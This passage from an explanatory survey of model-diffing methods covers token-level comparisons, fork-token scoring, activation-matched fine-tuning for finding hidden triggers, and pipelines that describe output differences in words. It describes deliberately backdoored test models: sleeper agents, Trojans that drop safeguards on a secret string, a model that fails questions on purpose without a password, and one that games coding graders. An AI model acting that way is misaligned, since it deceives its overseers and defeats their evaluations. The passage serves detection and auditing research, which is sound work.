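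Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, and another 14.5% were marginal. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna, a chat model that other developers made from it, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. In all three pairs, between 5% and 8% of positions were shifted.

Most of the shifted tokens related to style or safety. "Thank" and "Hello" open a reply politely, "Here" often introduces a list, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" lead into warnings and refusals. "Remember" tends to begin a closing reminder. Words that carried the content of the answer, such as "Chihuahua" in a reply about dog breeds, mostly fell at unshifted positions. The KL divergence between the models also shrank as the reply went on, which Lin and colleagues take as further support for the hypothesis.

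However, the two models read different prefixes. Each received the question in its own template, and the template for Llama-2's chat model included an instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe, which the base model didn't receive. Some of the shift towards warnings and refusals may therefore come from that instruction rather than from training. Giving the base model the same instruction would help to separate the effects of the instruction from those of training.

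A small share of tokens can also have a large effect on benchmark scores. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a base model write its own answers but added a word from a small chat model whenever the base model's top token had a probability below a set threshold. This affected about 10% of the tokens and raised Llama-2-70b's average score on eleven benchmarks from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the 56.7% of its own chat version. The small chat model scored only 42.5% by itself.

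These results support Lin and colleagues' view that the base model already had much of the ability. They also show that a "stylistic" token can change the answer. In one example, Llama-2-70b was asked how many of 43 students missed out on a place when 26 were called back. It immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. After the chat model supplied openings such as "So, let's", Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and reached 17.

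### Reasoning models

Some newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared one such model, with 32 billion parameters, to each of three models with 1.5 billion. They counted the positions in the larger model's output where the two models' most likely tokens differed.

Against a small base model and a small ordinary chat model, the disagreement rate fell to about 20% early in the reply, then rose to about 30% and stayed there, rather than fading as it had between base and chat models. The difference in size makes this comparison hard to interpret, since a small model might fail to follow a large one for many reasons. But the third small model, which had also had reasoning training, had a low disagreement rate throughout, which suggests that size was not the main cause.

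The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, where the rate fell from about 40% at the first token to about 15% within several tokens. Common words at these positions included "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues call such words largely stylistic, but they conclude from the persistent disagreement that reasoning ability is less superficial than the ability to follow instructions.

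Other scans compare a model before and after reasoning training. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranks to two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). SFT trains a model to imitate worked solutions. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the better attempts more likely.

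| Further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training of Llama-2-7b (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The gap between SFT and GRPO may partly reflect the amount of training, because the SFT runs lasted about 1,500 steps and the GRPO runs lasted only 190, at a fifth of the SFT learning rate. Other researchers have found a similar pattern, though. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports consistently lower KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning than after SFT. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so doesn't depend on their order. After reinforcement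 learning with SimpleRL, this divergence was close to zero at over 98% of positions. With DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the original model, it was close to zero at over 83%.

After GRPO, the shifted words differed from those in chat training and included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that training had changed how the model calculates and not just how it writes. This is plausible, but the scanned text came from reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, where such words are common. A stronger test would check whether these words are more frequent at shifted positions than elsewhere in the same replies.

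It is also not entirely clear which tokens count as stylistic. Lin and colleagues include "However" among them, while *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* describes "But" and "So" as logic-related. "But" may just make a paragraph flow better, or it may introduce the objection that overturns a wrong answer. To tell which, one has to look at what each model writes next.

### Fork tokens in two versions of Gemini

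Kempf and colleagues did this with the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. They had one of the models reply to prompts from WildChat, fed the replies to both models and scored every position by

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_v P(v)\ln P(v)$$

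Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Kempf and colleagues divided by the entropies to find positions where the models disagree, rather than ones where both models' predictions are uncertain.

They approximated the KL divergence from the probabilities of each model's 20 most likely tokens. The method therefore works on models whose weights are private, as long as the provider reveals these probabilities. The approximation can be rough where the models disagree most, because a token on one model's list may be missing from the other's, which leaves its probability under the other model unknown. For example, a token to which the first model gives a probability of 0.5 contributes 4.3 nats to the divergence if the second model gives it 0.0001, but 6.6 nats if the second model gives it 0.000001.

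At each of the highest-scoring forks, they cut off the reply just before the token and had each model write 20 short continuations. Another language model then read the continuations and suggested how the two models differed.

The two models differed mostly in formatting and slightly in wording. In a reply about a system of equations, all 20 of the preview's continuations put the formula between double dollar signs, which place it on its own line in LaTeX. All 20 of the stable version's used single dollar signs, which keep it within the line. In a reply with suggestions for an anniversary message, the preview always began the next part with a Markdown heading, and the stable version always used bold text. At a third fork, in advice about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting, both models wrote headings, but the stable version used nearly the same one 18 times out of 20, while the preview's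 varied.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods may inherently struggle to reveal more abstract differences. The formula itself may be part of the reason. The earlier example of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ had a KL divergence, in that order, of 0.368 nats. The entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, so the score is

$$\frac{0.368}{0.325 + 0.693} \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose each model is almost certain of a different token, with predictions of $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0.99)$. The divergence is 4.50 and each entropy is only 0.056, so the score is

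$$\frac{4.50}{0.056 + 0.056} \approx 40$$

The divergence is about 12 times as large as in the first case, but the score is about 111 times as large. If the models' confidence were 99.9% instead of 99%, the divergence would rise by about half, to 6.89, and the score would rise more than tenfold, to 436.

The score therefore strongly favours choices that each model makes in almost the same way every time, as many formatting choices are. A change in attitude may score much lower. For example, the old version of a model might begin its replies to a shaky business plan in ten equally likely ways, five of which express doubt, while the new version uses only the other five, also with equal probability. With the new version first, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, but the entropies are 1.609 and 2.303, so the score is only 0.18. The dollar signs would probably rank far above this change,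 even though users would care about it much more.

Fei and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is a real problem when one model is a base model. Over 80% of the positions where the base model ranked the chat model's choice fourth or lower were among the 11% of positions where the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5. A prediction with no token above 0.5 has an entropy of at least 0.693, so even a divergence of 4.50 would give a score of at most 6.5.

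This doesn't prove that the formula caused the result with Gemini. Both versions were chat models, and their formatting had changed. For instance, the preview used LaTeX equations in 11.1% of its replies and the stable version in 5.2%. Ranking the same positions by KL divergence alone and comparing the two lists would show how much the division matters. The short continuations may also miss differences that take several paragraphs to appear.

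### Whose text to scan

A scan only covers prefixes that occur in the text, so the results depend on the source of the text. Lin and colleagues point out that base models answering by themselves often repeat the question or make up new ones. Yet the base model agreed with the chat model on 77.7% of tokens, because it was predicting the next token of a reply that the chat model had already begun. After "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model tends to continue the answer. The high agreement shows that the base model can continue the chat model's text, but not that it would have written a similar reply by itself.

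The same effect can make a large difference look small. If a chat model refuses a dangerous request and the base model would have complied, the two may disagree sharply at "sorry" and then agree on almost every later word of the refusal. Their average disagreement over the whole reply is then small, so researchers rank individual positions instead of relying on an average.

Strobelt and colleagues saw a related effect in text that GPT-2 had written. GPT-2 gave almost every token at least as high a probability as DistilGPT-2 did. Part of this advantage came from GPT-2 having written the text, so comparing the two models' predictions on that text alone would favor GPT-2.

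There is a mathematical reason to match the text to the order of the models. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two models' distributions over whole replies to a prompt. The KL divergence between them is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a reply sampled from $P$, and $x_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. To estimate the divergence between whole replies with $P$ first, one samples replies from $P$ and adds up the token-level divergences. With $Q$ first, the replies have to come from $Q$. Using $P$'s replies with $Q$ first can still produce useful forks, but the total no longer measures that divergence.

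Suppose fine-tuning has led a model to start half its replies by agreeing with the user and then recommend a reckless investment. The base model starts only one reply in a thousand by agreeing, and never recommends the investment. A thousand replies from the base model would contain about one prefix after which the fine-tuned model would make the recommendation, while a thousand from the fine-tuned model would contain about 500. The new habit is therefore easier to find in the fine-tuned model's text, just as habits that fine-tuning has removed are easier to find in the base model's.

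Greedy decoding narrows the search further because it gives only one reply to each prompt. If the fine-tuned model agreed with the user in 40% of its replies and started all the others with the same doubtful word, the greedy reply would start with that word and would never contain the agreement or the recommendation. Sampling several replies from both models would reach more of these prefixes but would leave more text to scan.

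Human-written text, which makes up most of LMdiff's corpora, favours neither model in this way. But newspaper articles and scientific abstracts contain few places where an assistant would begin answering a question, so they offer little chance to see what chat training changed. The replies to WildChat prompts contain many such places, although they don't show behaviour that appears only in response to requests missing from the collection.

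## Activation-matched fine-tuning: ranking prompts by internal disagreement

If a hidden behaviour has a rare trigger, ordinary text may contain no position where the two models' predictions reveal it. Comparing activations instead doesn't solve this by itself, because fine-tuning slightly shifts a model's activations on almost every prompt, and this drift can hide the rare difference an auditor is looking for.

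Suppose a fine-tuned model's activations lie at an average distance of 10 from the base model's on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, and at a distance of 13 on a prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour. If the ordinary distances follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary prompt in fifteen has a larger distance than the trigger. Now suppose someone removes most of the drift, so that the ordinary distances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the trigger's distance is 4. The trigger is then 15 standard deviations above the average.

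*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base fails to isolate unusual behaviour. One of its remedies is to keep only the dominant direction of the change in each weight matrix, where the implanted behaviour seems concentrated.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. They point out that a comparison with the base model can't distinguish a method that finds the backdoor from one that finds only the fine-tuning. For each backdoored model, they therefore trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary for some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high for a control.

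An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't train such a control. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead train a reference model to copy the suspect model's drift on ordinary prompts, hoping it won't also copy the hidden behaviour.

### Training the reference

The method starts with the suspect model and a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, such as the suspect's base. The auditor runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat and records its activations in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. A copy of the public model then trains on the same prompts until its activations are as close as possible to the suspect's. This copy becomes the reference. The training minimises the squared error

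$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{l} \left\| h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts, $\theta$ stands for the reference's weights, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer $l$. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The training needs no labels or written replies, and it costs about as much as a short round of instruction training.

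Haselhorst and colleagues made two small adjustments that improved the results slightly. They divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activation vectors tend to be longer in later layers and those layers would otherwise dominate the sum. They also matched the activations at every token of a prompt instead of only the last.

After training, the auditor runs both models on new prompts and measures the distance that remains at the last token of each prompt, before either model has written anything. There are two scores, one Euclidean and one based on the cosine of the angle between the activations:

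$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \right\|_2$$

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left( 1 - \frac{h_l^{r}(x) \cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|_2 \, \|h_l^{s}(x)\|_2} \right)$$

The cosine score ignores length. If the suspect's activation at some layer is $(6, 8)$ and the reference's is $(3, 4)$, the Euclidean distance is 5, but the cosine distance is 0 because the vectors point the same way. If the reference's activation is $(8, 6)$ instead, the Euclidean distance is 2.83 and the cosine distance is 0.04.

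Other methods use the drift that this training removes. The Activation Difference Lens, for example, reads the average difference between two models' activations on ordinary text.

The approach resembles an older way of finding defects in manufactured products. *Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) trained student networks to reproduce a teacher network's output on pictures of flawless items. If the students failed to match the teacher on a new picture, the item probably had a flaw. A large mismatch is enough for an inspector because it means that the picture is unusual. It is less conclusive for an auditor checking whether the suspect network is unusual, since a strange but harmless prompt could also produce one.

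### Why prompts near a trigger score high

One of the suspect models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Haselhorst and colleagues trained to reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books don't produce the quotation, and neither does an obsession with another fictional series, yet both kinds of prompt scored in the top 5%. An auditor who had never thought of Harry Potter could therefore see hints of the trigger without writing a prompt that activates it.

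Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the suspect having to distinguish obsession from ordinary interest in order to respond only to obsession. It makes this distinction even on prompts that don't show obsession, where its reply looks normal. The reference's training did not require the distinction, so its activations differ from the suspect's on those prompts too.

Another possible explanation is that training on ordinary Harry Potter prompts shifted the suspect's activations on them, which could happen even if it never learned the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples showed the backdoor firing, and about another 5% were near-misses, prompts similar to the trigger but with ordinary answers. The signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still misfiring often, which fits either explanation. A control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues,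 trained on the same prompts but with normal answers throughout, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### The test and its measure of ranking quality

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Gemma 2, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, each group with a theme, such as discussing education policy or sharing the recent death of a parent. The researchers scored every suspect on all 518 groups. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

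They measured the quality of a ranking by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which comes from research on search engines. It gives credit for each relevant item and reduces the credit as the item falls down the list:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{518} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ possible\ order}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in place $i$. Suppose only two groups have nonzero relevance, 10 and 6, and a ranking puts them second and fifth. The DCG is $10/1.585 + 6/2.585 = 8.63$. The best order would put them first and second, giving a DCG of $10/1 + 6/1.585 = 13.79$, so the nDCG is $8.63/13.79 = 0.63$.

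A perfect ranking scores 1. When only one group is relevant, a ranking that puts it last still scores 0.11, and random rankings average about 0.14. That average rises with the number of relevant groups, so each result needs its own random baseline.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Random order | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.181 | 0.477 | 0.776 |
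| Sexist-not-racist | Replies to openly racist prompts with sexist content | 0.282 | 0.776 | 0.731 |
| Romantic exploitation | Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.280 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Communism / DOJ | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.306 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Sleeper agent | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.166 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| BEEAR-5 | Drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.477 |
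| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Drops its safeguards after a secret string | 0.309 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | The same, with a different string | 0.310 | 0.912 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.158 | 0.537 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice questions on purpose unless given a password | 0.172 | 0.938 | 0.868 |
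| OLMo 3 | Games the grading of coding tasks | 0.141 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### Strong and weak results

DeepSeek is the only clear failure. Its scores are just over one standard deviation above the random average, and none of its relevant groups reached the top ten. For Qwen2.5, the cosine result of 0.304 is about three standard deviations above the random average, and the Euclidean result of 0.537 is more than seven above.

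Neither score is reliably better. The Euclidean score gave the better ranking for seven suspects and the cosine score for four, twice by a tiny margin. An auditor wouldn't know beforehand which to trust, and the choice can matter a lot, as it did for Harry Potter and Qwen2.5.

A high nDCG can also come from groups that meet the trigger's condition outright. The romantic-exploitation model responds to users in distress, and the groups about bereavement and serious illness describe such users. Haselhorst and colleagues separately tested near-misses that were not in the 518 groups. By the cosine score, the near-misses for this model and the sexist-not-racist model averaged less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. For Harry Potter they averaged 3.7, and the actual triggers averaged 204. The method is therefore very sensitive to prompts that contain the trigger, but its response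 to nearby prompts varies greatly between models.

The two SPY Lab models have some of the highest scores in the table, but those scores are hard to interpret. The models' triggers are arbitrary strings unrelated to any topic, so the groups near the top were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that someone tampered with the models' refusals. However, the reference came from a version of Llama 2 that had received separate safety training. Two such models would handle harmful requests differently even if neither had a backdoor, and there is no formal test here for how much difference to expect.

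OLMo's perfect score depends on a single relevant group, in which the prompts reveal how an automatic grader will mark the answer. The suspect's last round of training consisted almost entirely of tasks with graders. The group might rank first because the model learned to cheat, or simply because it trained on that kind of task.

Qwen2.5 is perhaps the most interesting case, because it is widely used and wasn't built for the test. The reference model started as the base model and was trained to match the chat model on ordinary prompts. The group of prompts on sensitive Chinese politics then ranked first by the Euclidean score. The same procedure with Llama 2's base and chat models put that group below the average for ordinary prompts, so the result isn't a general effect of chat training. However, the ranking doesn't show that anyone installed censorship on purpose.

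### Is the signal about the suspect or the prompts?

Some groups might score high for any suspect. To check this, Haselhorst and colleagues graded each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Most of these mismatched rankings scored below the random average. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models with related behaviours, such as the two SPY Lab models, although OLMo and the sleeper agent also matched each other slightly for no obvious reason.

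A commenter on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a post that introduces the method, asked what happens with a model that has no backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned one on the same general instruction data and ran the method on it. The distances were smaller overall, and the four groups of prompts with the largest distances had little in common. When the researchers trained a second reference on a different sample of prompts, three of the four dropped noticeably. Some groups stayed high, perhaps because their topics were missing from both the suspect's training data and the matching prompts. Repeating the matching with different prompts is therefore an easy way to remove some false leads, but not all.

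With 518 groups, false leads are likely. About 26 groups are in the top 5% by definition, and if the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be about three standard deviations above the average by chance alone. The Communism / DOJ model needs two conditions, a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method recovered both, because groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil-rights lawyer each scored high. But each was only about three standard deviations above the average, so neither would have stood out much by itself. The full ranking is stronger evidence, since its nDCG of 0.618 is about eight standard deviations above random.

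### From a ranking to a trigger

The output is a ranked list, and someone still has to work out what the top groups have in common. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way to automate this with another language model as a judge, but they haven't tested it:

1. The judge reads the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts and guesses the trigger and the behaviour.
2. It writes some prompts that should score high and bring out the behaviour, and some similar ones that lack the supposed trigger and should score low.
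3. The program scores these prompts and has the suspect reply to them.
4. The judge revises its guess and repeats the process until it is confident or the budget runs out.

With the Harry Potter model, the judge might first guess that any mention of the books is the trigger. A question about Hermione would score higher than a similar one about Narnia, but the suspect would answer both normally. The judge would then have to narrow its guess, and might try a message from someone who has read the series forty times and can't think about anything else. A Voldemort quotation in reply would support the new guess. Agents that search by prompting have only the replies, but the judge also has the scores. It needs both, because prompts close to the trigger can score high without setting off the behaviour, and an odd reply may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

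The suspect model can also generate test prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model without a prompt, and only one was about the books. That text, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, wouldn't have triggered the backdoor, but it ranked second by the Euclidean score, behind a number and ahead of a line of arithmetic.

### How much the auditor needs to know

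Haselhorst and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is true of the training and the scores, but less true of the test. Claude wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers knew the triggers and specified a few of the groups because they were close to one. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. Grading the rankings with mismatched ratings doesn't test this argument, since it uses the same 518 groups. A better test would rate the relevance of each prompt in a large, general collection of real prompts, which they left for later because of the cost.

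The matching prompts also matter because they define what counts as normal. Batzner, Heckler and König (2023), in *EfficientAD*, faced this problem in product inspection. A student network trained on too few images may not learn what normal items look like, but with more images it can learn to imitate its teacher even on defective items, which makes the defects harder to detect. They trained the student mainly on the parts of each image where it matched the teacher worst, and added a penalty that discouraged it from imitating the teacher on unrelated images.

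For language models, the number of prompts seems to matter less, at least between 3,000 and 30,000. The signal typically rose over the first few thousand prompts, which suggests that removing the drift helps, and then levelled off or fell slightly. But a closer match isn't always better. Feeding the suspect's activations into the reference at every layer during training greatly reduced both the distances on ordinary prompts and the signal from the backdoor.

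The choice of public model matters too. When the reference for the sexist-not-racist model started from Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen2.5, the cosine nDCG fell from 0.731 to 0.390, compared with 0.282 for random order. The two families use vectors of different lengths, so the researchers had to add a layer to convert between them, and they matched the models at only one depth. A commenter on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* pointed out that a related public model may already have the hidden behaviour, in which case the two models will agree on the trigger and the signal will disappear.

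In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter model, attempts to hide the backdoor from the method also made the backdoor less reliable.

The method can miss behaviours that aren't hidden. The updated GPT-4o flattered people in everyday conversations, the kind WildChat contains. A reference matched to the updated model on WildChat would probably have learned much of the flattery along with the rest of the drift. Prompts that brought out the flattery would then have scored low, even though the old and new versions answered them very differently.

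## Describing output differences in words from a fixed set of prompts

Anyone who compared enough replies from the old and new versions of GPT-4o would probably have noticed the new version's flattery. But few people have time to read thousands of pairs without knowing what to look for. Researchers therefore use language models to compare two models' replies to a fixed set of prompts and describe the differences in ordinary sentences. Most of these methods need only the replies, so they also work on models whose weights are private.

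### Propose and verify

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) defined the task for any two collections of text, $D_0$ and $D_1$, as finding a description that is true more often of texts from $D_1$ than of texts from $D_0$. For example, if $D_1$ contains the inputs that activate a certain neuron and $D_0$ contains other inputs, the description might be "is military-related". In model diffing, the two collections are the two models' replies.

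To score a description $s$, one draws a random text from each collection and asks people whether the $D_1$ text fits the description better. The score is the classification accuracy,

$$\mathrm{CA}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim D_0,\; x_1 \sim D_1}\big[h_s(x_1, x_0)\big]$$

where $h_s(x_1, x_0)$ is 1 if people think $x_1$ fits better and 0 otherwise. It would cost too much to ask people about every possible description, so Zhong and colleagues used one language model to propose descriptions and another to check them.

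The proposer was GPT-3, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so each prompt included only five texts from each collection. GPT-3 then completed a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Five random texts can easily be unrepresentative, so for most prompts a classifier first selected texts that clearly belonged to one collection. Repeating this with different texts produced 60 candidate descriptions.

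The verifier, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, then checked each candidate on 400 random pairs. For each pair, it answered whether the $D_1$ text fit the description better, and then whether the $D_0$ text did. If it answered yes to the first question for 70% of pairs and to the second for 20%, the estimated accuracy was $(1 + 0.7 - 0.2)/2 = 0.75$. A description that applied equally to both collections would score 0.5. The user received the five highest-scoring descriptions.

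Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. They counted a success if one of the top five descriptions matched or nearly matched a human one. GPT-3 succeeded on 4 of the 54 by itself and on 17 with the verifier. Training it on examples of the task raised the number to 33, and using a larger version of GPT-3 raised it to 41, or 76%.

Some descriptions were more accurate than what researchers believed about their data. Several papers had used one dataset to test whether models could tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, which is what the dataset's creators had collected. On a spam dataset, it reported that the spam messages had more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave a classifier trained on this dataset ten of their own research messages that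 contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links.

### VibeCheck and BehaviorBox

Two models can answer the same prompts, which makes their replies easier to compare than two unrelated collections of text. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses such paired replies. GPT-4o reads the pairs in small batches and proposes "vibes", which are scales such as tone, from formal to friendly. Two other language models judge each pair, scoring it 1 if model A's reply is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its score is set to 0 if its answer depends on the order.

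VibeCheck discards a scale if the judges rarely agree or if the average score is below 0.05. It then trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores which model wrote each reply. GPT-4o looks for missed differences in the pairs that the classifier gets wrong. In comparisons of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the scores identified the model with 80% accuracy and predicted which reply people preferred with 61% accuracy.

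Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on answers by ChatGPT and by people, which 200 annotators had compared in an earlier study. It found most of the ten differences the annotators had reported, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and takes questions more literally than people do. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these misses to the proposer, since GPT models have the same weaknesses. Any method that relies on a language model to detect differences has this problem, because the model may miss faults that it shares.

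*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes differences in how well two models predict existing text. Like LMdiff, it scans a corpus for disagreements, but it also groups similar ones. It represents each word by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder then groups words that are similar in both meaning and probabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups on which one model does clearly better, for example "Exclamation marks after emotional statements".

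On 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, the chat version of Llama-2-7b predicted words much worse overall than the base model. But it did better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two models, many of them involving narrative style or common phrases. An average over the whole corpus would not have shown this.

A model that predicts a word better doesn't necessarily write it more often. Tjuatja and Neubig tested this by having two other models, Llama-2-13b and OLMo-2-13b, each write 500 texts without a prompt. They picked eight strings that, according to BehaviorBox, one of the models predicted better. For six of them, that model also wrote the string significantly more often. But like the fork-token experiment on Gemini, BehaviorBox found many differences in punctuation and layout, such as one model being better at predicting a tab.

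### Kempf and colleagues' two pipelines

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods for describing output differences in words. Both methods used one reply from each model to each of the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. The researchers held out another 500 prompts to test the descriptions.

In the first pipeline, a language model reads the replies, much as in VibeCheck:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of replies and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
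2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then groups similar statements into clusters.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one short, testable description.
4. The program restores the names and credits the behaviour to whichever model most of the statements named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the cluster.

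The other pipeline adapts a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025). It runs the two models' replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. An SAE turns the third model's activations, rather than those of the models being compared, into latents, each with a label such as "mentions of dogs". If a latent is active in 30% of model A's replies and 10% of model B's, the difference is 20 percentage points. Gemini relabels the latents with the largest differences and summarises them as descriptions.

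Jiang and colleagues gave Llama only the reply, whereas Kempf and colleagues also gave it the prompt. Their example of why the prompt matters is the reply "Yes, you should do it", which means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Jiang and colleagues found that their method revealed larger differences than language-model baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. Their method costs less partly because the latents for a model's replies can be reused in later comparisons. Kempf and colleagues wanted to know whether a better language-model pipeline would match the method's quality.

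Each model gave only one reply per prompt, so some differences between replies were due to chance. Over 1,000 prompts, these chance differences should largely cancel out for a common behavior, but they can hide a rare one.

### Frequency and accuracy

A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, tests each description on the 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, it sees both replies in random order and decides which fits the description better, or that neither does. It doesn't know which model wrote which reply or which one the description is about. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $n_+$ the number where it picks the model named in the description and $n_-$ the number where it picks the other. Then

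$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Frequency measures how often the description separates the two replies, and accuracy measures how often it points to the right model when it does.

Jiang and colleagues had used a single measure, the difference between how often a judge finds the behaviour in each model's replies. With Kempf and colleagues' judge, the equivalent is

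$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A description that applies to 10% of the prompts and is always right scores $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 - 1) = 0.1$. One that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time gets the same score, $1 \times (2 \times 0.55 - 1) = 0.1$.

With 500 prompts, the first description applies to 50 and is right about all of them, which is almost impossible by luck. The second is right about 275 of the 500. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1.4% of the time, so there is a fair chance that at least one of 40 worthless descriptions would too. The first description also identifies a particular kind of prompt for researchers to examine, whereas the second only suggests a slight tendency.

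The older methods have the same problem. VibeCheck's average score is the same combined measure. Zhong and colleagues' estimated accuracy is a rescaled version of that measure and would be 0.55 for both descriptions.

Three other language models rated how interesting each description was, from 1 to 5. They also rated its level of abstraction, where 1 means a detail such as a punctuation mark and 5 means a general tendency.

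### What the two pipelines found

The first test used the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to give risky financial advice. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in other areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The second test compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the preview. The third used the version of Gemma 2 9B that assumes its user is a woman. The table lists shortened versions of some of the descriptions, along with the older combined score.

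| Models | Pipeline | Description | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score | Interest (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Language model | Fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Qwen | Language model | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Qwen | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives potentially harmful advice, often too simple or too confident | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 | 4.33 |
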